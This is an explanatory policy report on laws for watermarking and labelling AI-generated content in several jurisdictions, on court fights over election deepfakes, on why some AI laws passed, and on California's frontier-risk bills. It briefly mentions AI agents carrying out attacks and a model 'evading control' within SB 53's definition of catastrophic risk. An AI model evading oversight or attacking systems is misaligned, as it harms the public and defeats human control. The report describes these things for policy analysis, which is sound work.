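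An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator shifts pixel values very slightly, in a pattern that a detector with the right key can recognize. Google had put its watermark, SynthID, in more than ten billion images and video frames, according to an October 2025 Google DeepMind paper.

Text can carry a watermark too. When several words would fit almost equally well, the model slightly favors some of them according to a secret rule, and a detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would mark text. The mark adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user. Some critics expected it to make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality falls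 only in very short texts, and that she and the large providers had agreed on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

### One image from generator to group chat

A man in Fresno asks a mainstream image generator for a photorealistic picture of a mayoral candidate accepting an envelope of cash. The file he downloads has a small logo in one corner, a signed record in its metadata, and a watermark in its pixels.

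He crops out the corner containing the logo. If his editing program supports the C2PA standard, it adds a signed entry recording the crop. Otherwise it drops the record or leaves one that no longer matches the picture. The watermark will probably survive, since designers expect people to crop and resize images.

Next he takes a screenshot, which creates a new file with none of the old metadata. When he uploads it, the social media site compresses it again. Many sites would have discarded the metadata even if he had uploaded the original. According to the committee's analysis, screenshots, compression and ordinary editing software can easily strip watermarks too. That is true of weak watermarks, but developers build better ones to withstand these changes.

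A voter who receives the picture in a group chat sees no mark. The watermark may still be there, but she needs the right detector to find it. California law requires each provider to offer a free detection tool, but only for that provider's own output, so she might have to try several. C2PA partly remedies this by using a watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere. This works only if the site or the voter's software looks for it.

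A watermark can also make a genuine photograph look fake. Someone can feed the photograph into an AI generator that returns it almost unchanged but adds an AI watermark. A politician caught in a real scandal could then point to the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU splits labeling duties between providers, which supply generative systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If the man from Fresno lived in Lyon and posted his picture as a private citizen, the generator's provider would have to mark it, but he would not have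 to label it because personal use does not make him a deployer.

These duties began on August 2, 2026. The package of amendments that banned nudification tools also gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Those systems included most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026), so the marking duty is only days old for many familiar products. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

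The Act gives little detail on how to mark content, and a voluntary code provides it. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organizations had signed by early August. The law firm Reed Smith advises clients that signing does not prove compliance, but that regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code and may reduce their fines. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

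The Commission's final guidelines, which Reed Smith summarizes, show that deepfakes are hard to define. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count as one, because such a person could plausibly exist. An advertisement that places a real product against an AI-made background needs no label, but one that makes the product look better than it is must be labeled. Filmmakers must disclose AI-generated actors but usually not AI-generated scenery. Nobody has to label images made before August 2, 2026.

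A social media site that only distributes other people's deepfakes is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to detect or display marks. Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a provider can comply fully even if the people who see an image never learn that AI made it. Providers must make their watermark detection work together by February 2, 2027, which should help people check images they already suspect.

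### California's AI Transparency Act

The Assembly committee describes California's plan as having three parts: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display the labels prominently online. SB 942, passed in 2024, covers the first part. AB 853, passed in 2025, added duties for platforms and camera makers and delayed SB 942's start to August 2, 2026. SB 1000 rewrote much of the amended Act on September 30, 2026, effective immediately, less than two months after the Act began to apply.

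According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in California must now embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio it produces, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Minor changes such as cropping do not trigger the requirement. Unlike the EU's rules, the requirement does not cover text.

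SB 942 had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold but also the duty to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic. TechNet, an industry group, called the labels unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that they are the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. Both groups said they would support the bill if legislators amended it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 33 votes to 1.

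Providers keep some responsibility for systems they license to others. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation of the Act, with each day of noncompliance counted separately.

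From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a recognized standard and show it to users. They must also let users view or download the data rather than strip it out, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. Until these duties begin, the voter in the group chat is unlikely to see any mark that survived. Websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Rules for cameras and recorders follow in 2028.

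Governor Newsom signed a separate ban on deleting digital watermarks on the same day as SB 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Utah and Washington also have 2026 laws on disclosing AI content or its provenance, according to Orrick.

### China, India and South Korea

China was the first of these jurisdictions to put a comprehensive labeling system into force, in September 2025. Services that generate content must add labels people can see or hear, along with hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms check each upload and label it as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only detects signs of AI. Users can ask a service for a file without the visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labeling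 it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let users create realistic synthetic content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label synthetic uploads. The government dropped a draft requirement that visual labels cover at least 10% of the image. A platform that knowingly lets violations through can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which may worry a large company more than a fixed fine.

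South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it, label its output, and clearly disclose when realistic images, audio or video are synthetic. These duties apply to AI businesses rather than to ordinary users who post the results. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

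| Rule | Who must mark what | Must platforms detect or display marks? | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers: machine-readable marks on all media. Deployers: visible labels on deepfakes and some text | No, if they only distribute content | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; older systems since December 2 |
| California | Providers: hidden disclosures in images, video and audio | Yes, large platforms from January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day | In force for providers |
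| China | Generation services: visible and hidden labels | Yes, both | Set by other laws | In force since September 2025 |
| India | Services that create synthetic content: visible labels and metadata | Large platforms must check users' declarations and label | Possible loss of protection from liability | In force since February 2026 |
| South Korea | AI businesses: notice and labels | No | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; fines suspended for at least a year |

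### Election deepfakes in court

American states legislated on election deepfakes before general labeling. Some require a disclaimer on political material that AI has altered. Others ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates for a period before an election, usually if the person spreading them intends to mislead voters or hurt the candidate. Mills (2026) counts more than 30 state frameworks in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*.

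California passed three laws on deceptive or AI-altered election content in 2024. AB 2839 banned distributing certain deceptive election content, AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it, and AB 2355 required campaign advertisements to disclose AI alterations. That July, Elon Musk had shared a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself a "diversity hire". Christopher Kohls, who made the video and presented it as a parody, sued over the new laws, and X, Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee joined the litigation.

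Judge John Mendez struck down two of the laws in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from most liability for what users post, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Because AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, California had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez held that it was not, since the state could have relied on narrower rules or on candidates answering falsehoods with the truth. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer, in text so large that Kohls said it would fill his screen. The disclosure law for campaign advertisements remained in place.

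A court also struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law on First Amendment grounds. Mills lists Montana among the states whose laws courts struck down, but the Montana ruling was narrower. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes a political committee that had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Three candidates complained, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, a judge barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer while the case continues, but the law still applies to everyone else.

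Montana's law only required disclosure, but a judge still found it likely unconstitutional, so requiring a label instead of a ban does not guarantee that a law will survive in court. One weakness was probably its focus on attacks. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements. A campaign could use AI to flatter its own candidate without a disclaimer, and the judge found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content.

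Minnesota's criminal ban fared better at first. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it because Kohls, who had also sued there, lacked standing and his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

The Harris video and the Slovak recording gave legislators concrete examples of the harm, but such examples count for less in court. A judge asks whether the law also restricts satire and honest criticism, and whether a narrower rule would be enough. Election deepfakes are harder to regulate than sexual ones because American law protects political speech most strongly. The requirement to embed hidden disclosures, like the requirement for reminders in chatbot laws, is easier to defend in court, and it leaves users free to say what they like.

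### Measured results

Before these duties applied, most image generators did not mark their images properly. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had adequate visible labeling of deepfakes. These percentages count systems rather than images, so the share of images that are marked could be much higher if the most popular generators comply.

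Platforms made little use of existing marks on AI content. In 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of them. That October, *The Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video carrying C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and they had to open the video's description to find the note. Both tests predate the European and Californian duties, so they provide a baseline for judging the laws.

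Watermarks hold up poorly against people determined to remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack that needs no access to the detector and no knowledge of how the watermark works. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark tested was detectable in only 43% of images. In a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, the winning team erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. A casual user will not go to this trouble, but the Hong Kong fraudsters might, or they could run an open model with the watermarking code deleted.

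Labels also may not correct what people believe. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, and told some of them that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. This is weaker evidence against labeling fake videos, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a video's force depends on the event having happened.

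Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested that case in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who were warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

Labels can also reduce trust in true content. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling them false. An AI label may therefore discourage people from spreading a fake, but it will also make them trust an accurate chart made with AI less.

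### Provenance rules and frontier risk

The link between these rules and catastrophic risk is weak, because a watermark does not limit what a model can do. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack does not need to publish the output, and anyone who steals a model can turn off its watermark. The EU's guidelines also exempt source code and messages between machines from marking, and those are the outputs that matter most in a cyberattack by AI agents. The AI Act deals with loss of control and weapons of mass destruction through separate duties on the developers of the most advanced models.

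Provenance rules are of some use against mass manipulation, which the Commission also counts among the large-scale risks of those models. Investigators could trace a propaganda campaign's posts to one provider if the campaign used a mainstream model and left the marks in, but the worst offenders are the least likely to do so.

Some of the legal mechanisms in these rules may prove more useful than the watermarks. California's licensing rule requires a developer to act when it learns that a licensee has disabled a required feature, and its hosting rule covers websites that distribute model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A legislature could write similar duties for safeguards that stop models from helping with weapons. The EU's guidelines also require AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, which comes close to the identifiers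 that Hendrycks and colleagues propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But such duties would burden developers and open-model hosts far more than watermarking does, so California's lopsided Senate vote on labeling is a poor guide to their chances of passing.

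## Did these laws pass because the harms were visible?

The record suggests that some of these laws passed because the harms were visible, but it contradicts that explanation for others. The explanation seems obvious for the deepfake and chatbot laws, since visible harms are likely to be prominent in the minds of voters and legislators. A parent can picture a forged nude of a classmate or a teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has seen AI escape human control and cause a catastrophe. If legislatures respond mainly to visible injuries, supporters of frontier-risk measures may have to wait until one occurs.

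### What four theories predict

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how issues reach the legislative agenda. In Signé's summary (*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, 2026), three "streams" run through a political system more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. A new policy becomes possible when all three come together during a short "policy window", which a crisis or a persistent advocate can open.

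Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so someone may need to have one ready. Most opportunities to change policy pass unused. For AI, Kingdon's theory predicts laws where a workable bill already existed when a harm became news, and few where legislators had to invent the remedy.

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, widely reported harms that push an issue onto the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), he contrasts the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The spill did highly visible damage, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The nuclear accident had intangible effects and led to less change because the debate was already polarized. According to Signé, Birkland found that an event's influence depends on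 existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to act on it.

This theory predicts new laws after an injury with a clear cause, but little legislation after a near miss. The 2026 attack by AI agents that Amodei cites looks more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez. Sexual deepfakes fit the theory only loosely. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event is too broad and should cover only sudden, unpredictable events. Deepfake abuse instead built up through many separate incidents over several years.

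Research suggests that single cases matter partly because people respond more strongly to victims they can identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl they have read about but resist a tax that would prevent many deaths among strangers. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let participants donate part of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about a named seven-year-old in Mali gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about hunger. On this view, a bill with a named victim should pass more easily than one that protects people nobody can name yet. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no such difference. Giving to charity is also very different from voting on a bill.

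James Q. Wilson's theory concerns who pays for a policy and who gains from it. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out Wilson's four types:

| Who bears the costs | Who gets the benefits | Wilson's name for the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone | Almost everyone | Majoritarian |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest-group |
| Almost everyone | A small group | Client |
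| A small group | Almost everyone | Entrepreneurial |

Frontier-risk measures belong in the last row, since a few developers would pay for protection that everyone shares. Melnick, a political scientist, uses the example of clean air to explain why theorists expected laws of this kind to fail. Each citizen gains only a little and has no reason to organize, while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Congress nevertheless passed strong clean-air laws. Wilson argued that a skilled advocate, the "entrepreneur" of the name, can use a scandal or crisis to rouse people who would otherwise stay quiet. A visible harm should therefore matter most when a well-organized industry opposes the bill. It should matter little for passing a ban on publishing sexual deepfakes, because the people the ban punishes have no lobby.

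DeLong repeats an objection to Wilson's scheme from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how a policy's costs and benefits will be distributed. Much AI policy involves this uncertainty, especially about jobs.

### What Americans fear and what they vote on

In surveys, voters express a great deal of worry about AI but give it very little weight when choosing a candidate, so whether the issue counts as prominent depends on which of the two is measured.

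Many people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March 2026, 70% of respondents told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would decrease job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The other options were that AI would increase them or make little difference. The March sample was 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In June, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten respondents to a Gallup and Bentley University poll expected fewer jobs within a decade.

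Pew also asked how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by August 2023. It has hardly moved since, and was 52% in June 2026, while the number of state AI laws has risen sharply. General unease about AI therefore cannot explain why chatbot laws began in 2025 rather than in 2023 or 2024.

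Polls began to commonly find worry about human survival in September 2026, after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Could potentially" sets a low bar, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred might reasonably be somewhat concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. Eighty-six percent supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

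Other polls from that autumn had similar results. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found concern about jobs in both parties, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want development slowed but not stopped. All of these polls came after legislatures had passed most of the laws, so they cannot have caused those laws to pass.

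AI does much worse when people rank issues. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Senior congressional staffers had a similar impression of voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them expected the cost of living to be among the three most important issues in the midterm elections, and 6% expected AI or data centers to be.

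The September warnings do not seem to have changed the order of voters' priorities much. The economy, health care and the war in Iran ranked highest in Gallup's late October results (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which AI also ranked well behind the economy and living costs. Voters who care about AI may not know which party to reward. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

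These rankings count against the idea that the deepfake and chatbot laws passed because voters demanded them. The 6% in Jain's survey covers AI as a whole, including deepfakes and chatbots, so few people can have considered either a top issue. If prominence made the difference, it was probably prominence among legislators, who may remember a hearing with a grieving parent even if national polls do not change.

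Research on Congress gives some support for treating public and legislative attention separately. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff that compared discussion of AI on social media with policymakers' attention to it. The public led policymakers on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its ethical implications, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. Schiff measured attention rather than laws, but the finding is awkward for the salience theory because public pressure seems to work best on economic questions such as jobs, where legislatures have done little.

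### Nine cases

In the table below, a harm is prominent if, before legislatures acted or declined to act, journalists had widely reported cases with identifiable victims or most of the public had expressed concern.

| Harm or proposal | Was it prominent? | What legislatures did | Does salience explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes: schoolgirls and celebrities as victims | Federal law in 2025 and many state laws | Yes |
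| Companion chatbots, in the states | Yes: deaths of named teenagers | 14 laws in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| Election deepfakes | Yes: the Harris video, the Slovak recording | Laws in more than 30 states, some blocked by courts | Yes |
| Data centers | Yes: electricity bills and local opposition | 28 laws in the first half of 2026, many of them restrictive | Yes |
| Child-safety and chatbot bills in Congress | Yes: the same deaths | Committee approvals and a House vote, but no law | No |
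| DEFIANCE Act | Yes: celebrity and school victims | Passed the Senate; no House vote | No |
| Job losses | Yes in polls, but without a single defining event | No general limit on replacing workers with AI | No |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Little: victims seldom know | Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 | Partly |
| Frontier risks | Little, until September 2026 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | No |

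These are important cases rather than a random sample, and it is easier to call a harm prominent once a law has passed. The table is therefore most useful for finding where the theory fails.

State chatbot laws are the best evidence that visible harms led to legislation, mainly because of the timing. No state passed a chatbot law in 2024. After Setzer's mother sued Character.AI that October, states passed five such laws in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. Party politics does not easily explain the increase. Brennen notes that two Democratic states passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control followed in 2026. But most of the 14 laws build on the two from 2025, so they were not 14 separate reactions to a tragedy. Once California and New York had shown that such a law could pass, legislators in other states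 could copy it.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed building an AI data center in their community, and the most common reason was electricity costs. People pay electricity bills every month, so data centers became a prominent issue without a disaster or a famous victim.

Colorado's 2024 act addressed a present harm, unfair treatment by software that helps decide on jobs, loans and housing. This harm is mostly invisible, because rejected applicants rarely learn that an algorithm was involved, let alone that it treated someone else better. The act's passage is therefore evidence against the salience theory, although its weak defense two years later supports the theory.

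According to Engine, an advocacy group for startups, the replacement for Colorado's original AI act dropped the risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of care in favor of notices and disclosures. The state had already delayed the original act. A lawsuit followed, which the Justice Department joined, and a court order paused enforcement before the act took effect.

In the same session, Colorado restricted AI in mental health therapy and barred health insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated group data. The legislature retreated on a broad harm that is hard to see while acting on two that a patient would notice. Visibility may explain the difference, but cost is just as plausible an explanation. The 2024 act would have burdened employers, lenders and landlords across the economy, whereas the new rules affect therapists, insurers and their suppliers.

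Job losses show that widespread fear of a harm is not enough to get a law passed. An employer who dismisses 200 people can blame falling sales, so the cause is seldom clear in Birkland's sense. Kingdon's policy stream also contains no agreed remedy. Legislators could tax automation, pay for retraining or limit layoffs, but each option would have powerful opponents. The nearest enacted rules, such as California's No Robo Bosses Act, govern how employers use AI to manage workers, not whether they can replace workers with it.

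The bills in Congress reached the agenda but have not become law. Signé describes a revision of Kingdon's theory by Herweg and colleagues (2015) that separates two windows. A problem and a solution come together in the agenda window to produce a proposal. The proposal then needs a decision window, in which the parties' seat counts and veto powers determine whether it passes. The House approved its child-safety package, but supporters still have to reconcile it with the Senate's duty of care. A state legislature controlled by one party has fewer such obstacles, which helps explain why the same deaths led to state laws but not federal ones.

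Frontier laws are the clearest exception, since three states passed them without a catastrophe. Illinois's legislature approved its bill around the time of Jain's survey, when only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Brennen lists frontier regulation as a project of Democratic-led states, where supporters needed to persuade one party's leaders rather than the public. The issue's low prominence may have helped, because neither party had yet made it part of its identity. But in 2026 only Illinois joined California and New York in passing a frontier law.

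### Cost, legal models and sponsors

Perhaps legislators passed laws that large companies would accept. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that companies with a concentrated stake shape regulation more than scattered consumers do. Signé cites newer work by Khanal and colleagues, who find that large technology companies also influence the agenda by drawing attention to some AI issues and away from others. Several cases fit this explanation. Deepfake bans place little burden on mainstream developers. Two industry groups backed California's first chatbot law as the alternative to a stricter one. OpenAI endorsed the frontier bill in Illinois after opposing earlier ones.

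Cost explains Colorado's retreat and the trouble over the duty of care better than visibility does. But it doesn't explain why the DEFIANCE Act has stalled, since the act would cost companies almost nothing, or why Tennessee passed a law that Engine strongly opposes. Engine says the law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do ordinary things such as simulating human conversation or providing emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. According to DeLong, Wilson himself thought the theory that regulated companies control their regulators was much too simple.

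Existing legal models also helped. Legislators who wanted to ban sexual deepfakes could add a few words to a law on intimate photographs, and those who wanted to protect children from chatbots could draw on decades of rules for products and media. This mostly supports Kingdon's point about ready solutions. But a legal model is not enough on its own. American civil-rights law has covered discrimination in hiring and housing since the 1960s, yet broad laws on algorithmic discrimination did badly.

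Powerful sponsors mattered for the Take It Down Act, which had the First Lady's support and a Republican senator as its lead author. But Paris Hilton's campaigning has not brought the DEFIANCE Act to a House vote, and no single sponsor backed the chatbot laws in 14 states. Sponsors also choose causes that already have public sympathy, then make the harm better known through hearings and press conferences. Some of the visibility that seems to have produced these laws therefore came from the effort to pass them.

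### The executive order of December 2025

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but he also named kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including those on child safety and on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". States were active in both areas in 2026.

Brennen thinks the order helped shape what legislators passed. A state that regulated AI risked a federal lawsuit or the loss of broadband money, and legislators could see from the exemptions where that risk was smallest. He thinks the exemptions may have softened the order's chilling effect. He adds that both subjects would probably have attracted a lot of attention even without the order.

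The timing fits Brennen's view but cannot prove it. By December 2025, state legislators had also seen the lawsuits over the teenagers' deaths and the new laws in California and New York, and any of these could have led to the many chatbot laws of 2026. Chatbot laws were already increasing before the order. Brennen's center at New York University had predicted in its last annual report that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation.

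Other figures do not clearly show that the order influenced state laws either. States had passed 27 data center laws by July 1, 2025, and 28 by the same date in 2026, so the exemption did not noticeably raise the number. The laws shifted from tax breaks toward restrictions, but rising electricity bills could explain that just as well. States also passed laws on health insurers and pricing, which Brennen does not name as exempt areas.

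If fear of losing broadband money held states back, the states with the most at stake should have passed the fewest AI laws. But states that enacted an AI law stood to receive $874 million on average, compared with $780 million for the others. This result depends on California, which has a very large allocation and didn't sign its AI laws until September. In July, the averages were $742 million for states with an AI law and $921 million for the others.

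A stronger test would follow the same states before and after the order, and compare their chatbot bills with bills on a subject that was equally prominent but not exempt. Even a clear result would not explain why the White House exempted child safety. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Engine reports that a later attempt to override those laws through the annual defense bill failed amid bipartisan opposition. An order that attacked protections for children would have been hard to defend. So the exemption may be one way visible harms influenced the laws, rather than a separate cause.

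### How much salience explains

The visibility of harms explains fairly well which present harms legislators addressed, and when. Without the reported deaths, states would probably not have gone from no chatbot laws in 2024 to 14 in the first half of 2026. Visibility probably also explains much of the gap between the numbers of chatbot and frontier laws, because that gap opened when legislators introduced far more chatbot bills.

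Visible harm greatly helps to get a bill written and heard, but it is much worse at predicting whether the bill passes. Organized opposition explains several of the failures, including those of bills on job losses, Colorado's retreat, and the dispute in Congress over a duty of care. Neither visibility nor opposition explains two other cases. The DEFIANCE Act has sympathetic victims and few organized opponents, but House leaders have not scheduled a vote. Three states passed frontier AI laws without a prior catastrophe and with little attention from voters, even though the costs fall on some of the richest companies in the world.

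## Which frontier-risk measures became law?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. These laws require developers to report serious incidents and explain how they manage the risks. None requires developers to get permission before training a model or limits the model's size.

### California in 2024 and 2025

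California's legislature passed its first frontier bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model or putting it to work inside the company.

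The bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut the customer off. Several transition plans recommend similar monitoring of chips, but no frontier law enacted since then in the three states includes such a duty.

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, shared the industry's concerns (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

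In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Most of the AI laws he signed that month concerned deepfakes and digital likenesses, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. He also signed SB 942, a labeling law. The contrast seems to support the theory that governors sign bills about visible harms and reject bills about hypothetical ones, though Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis and judged models by their size. He argued that a small, specialized model might be more dangerous than a large one, while the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

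Wiener's second bill, SB 53, hardly answers the objection about size. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. He had asked a group of experts to study frontier policy in the meantime, and SB 53 drew on their report, which gave him the empirical basis he had wanted. The other big change was in what the state could demand. SB 53 omits:

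- the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk;
- the duty to be able to shut a model down;
- yearly audits by outsiders;
- the checks on customers of computing clusters;
- a new state board to oversee frontier models;
- damages, and penalties tied to the cost of training.

The last omission greatly reduces a company's potential losses. Suppose the computing power to train a model cost $200 million. Under SB 1047, a violation that injured someone could have brought a penalty of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat offense, plus any damages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

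Several duties survived in a milder form in California's SB 53, whose enacted text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a serious danger or a violation.

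SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours.

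Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes they made in response to opposition. They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

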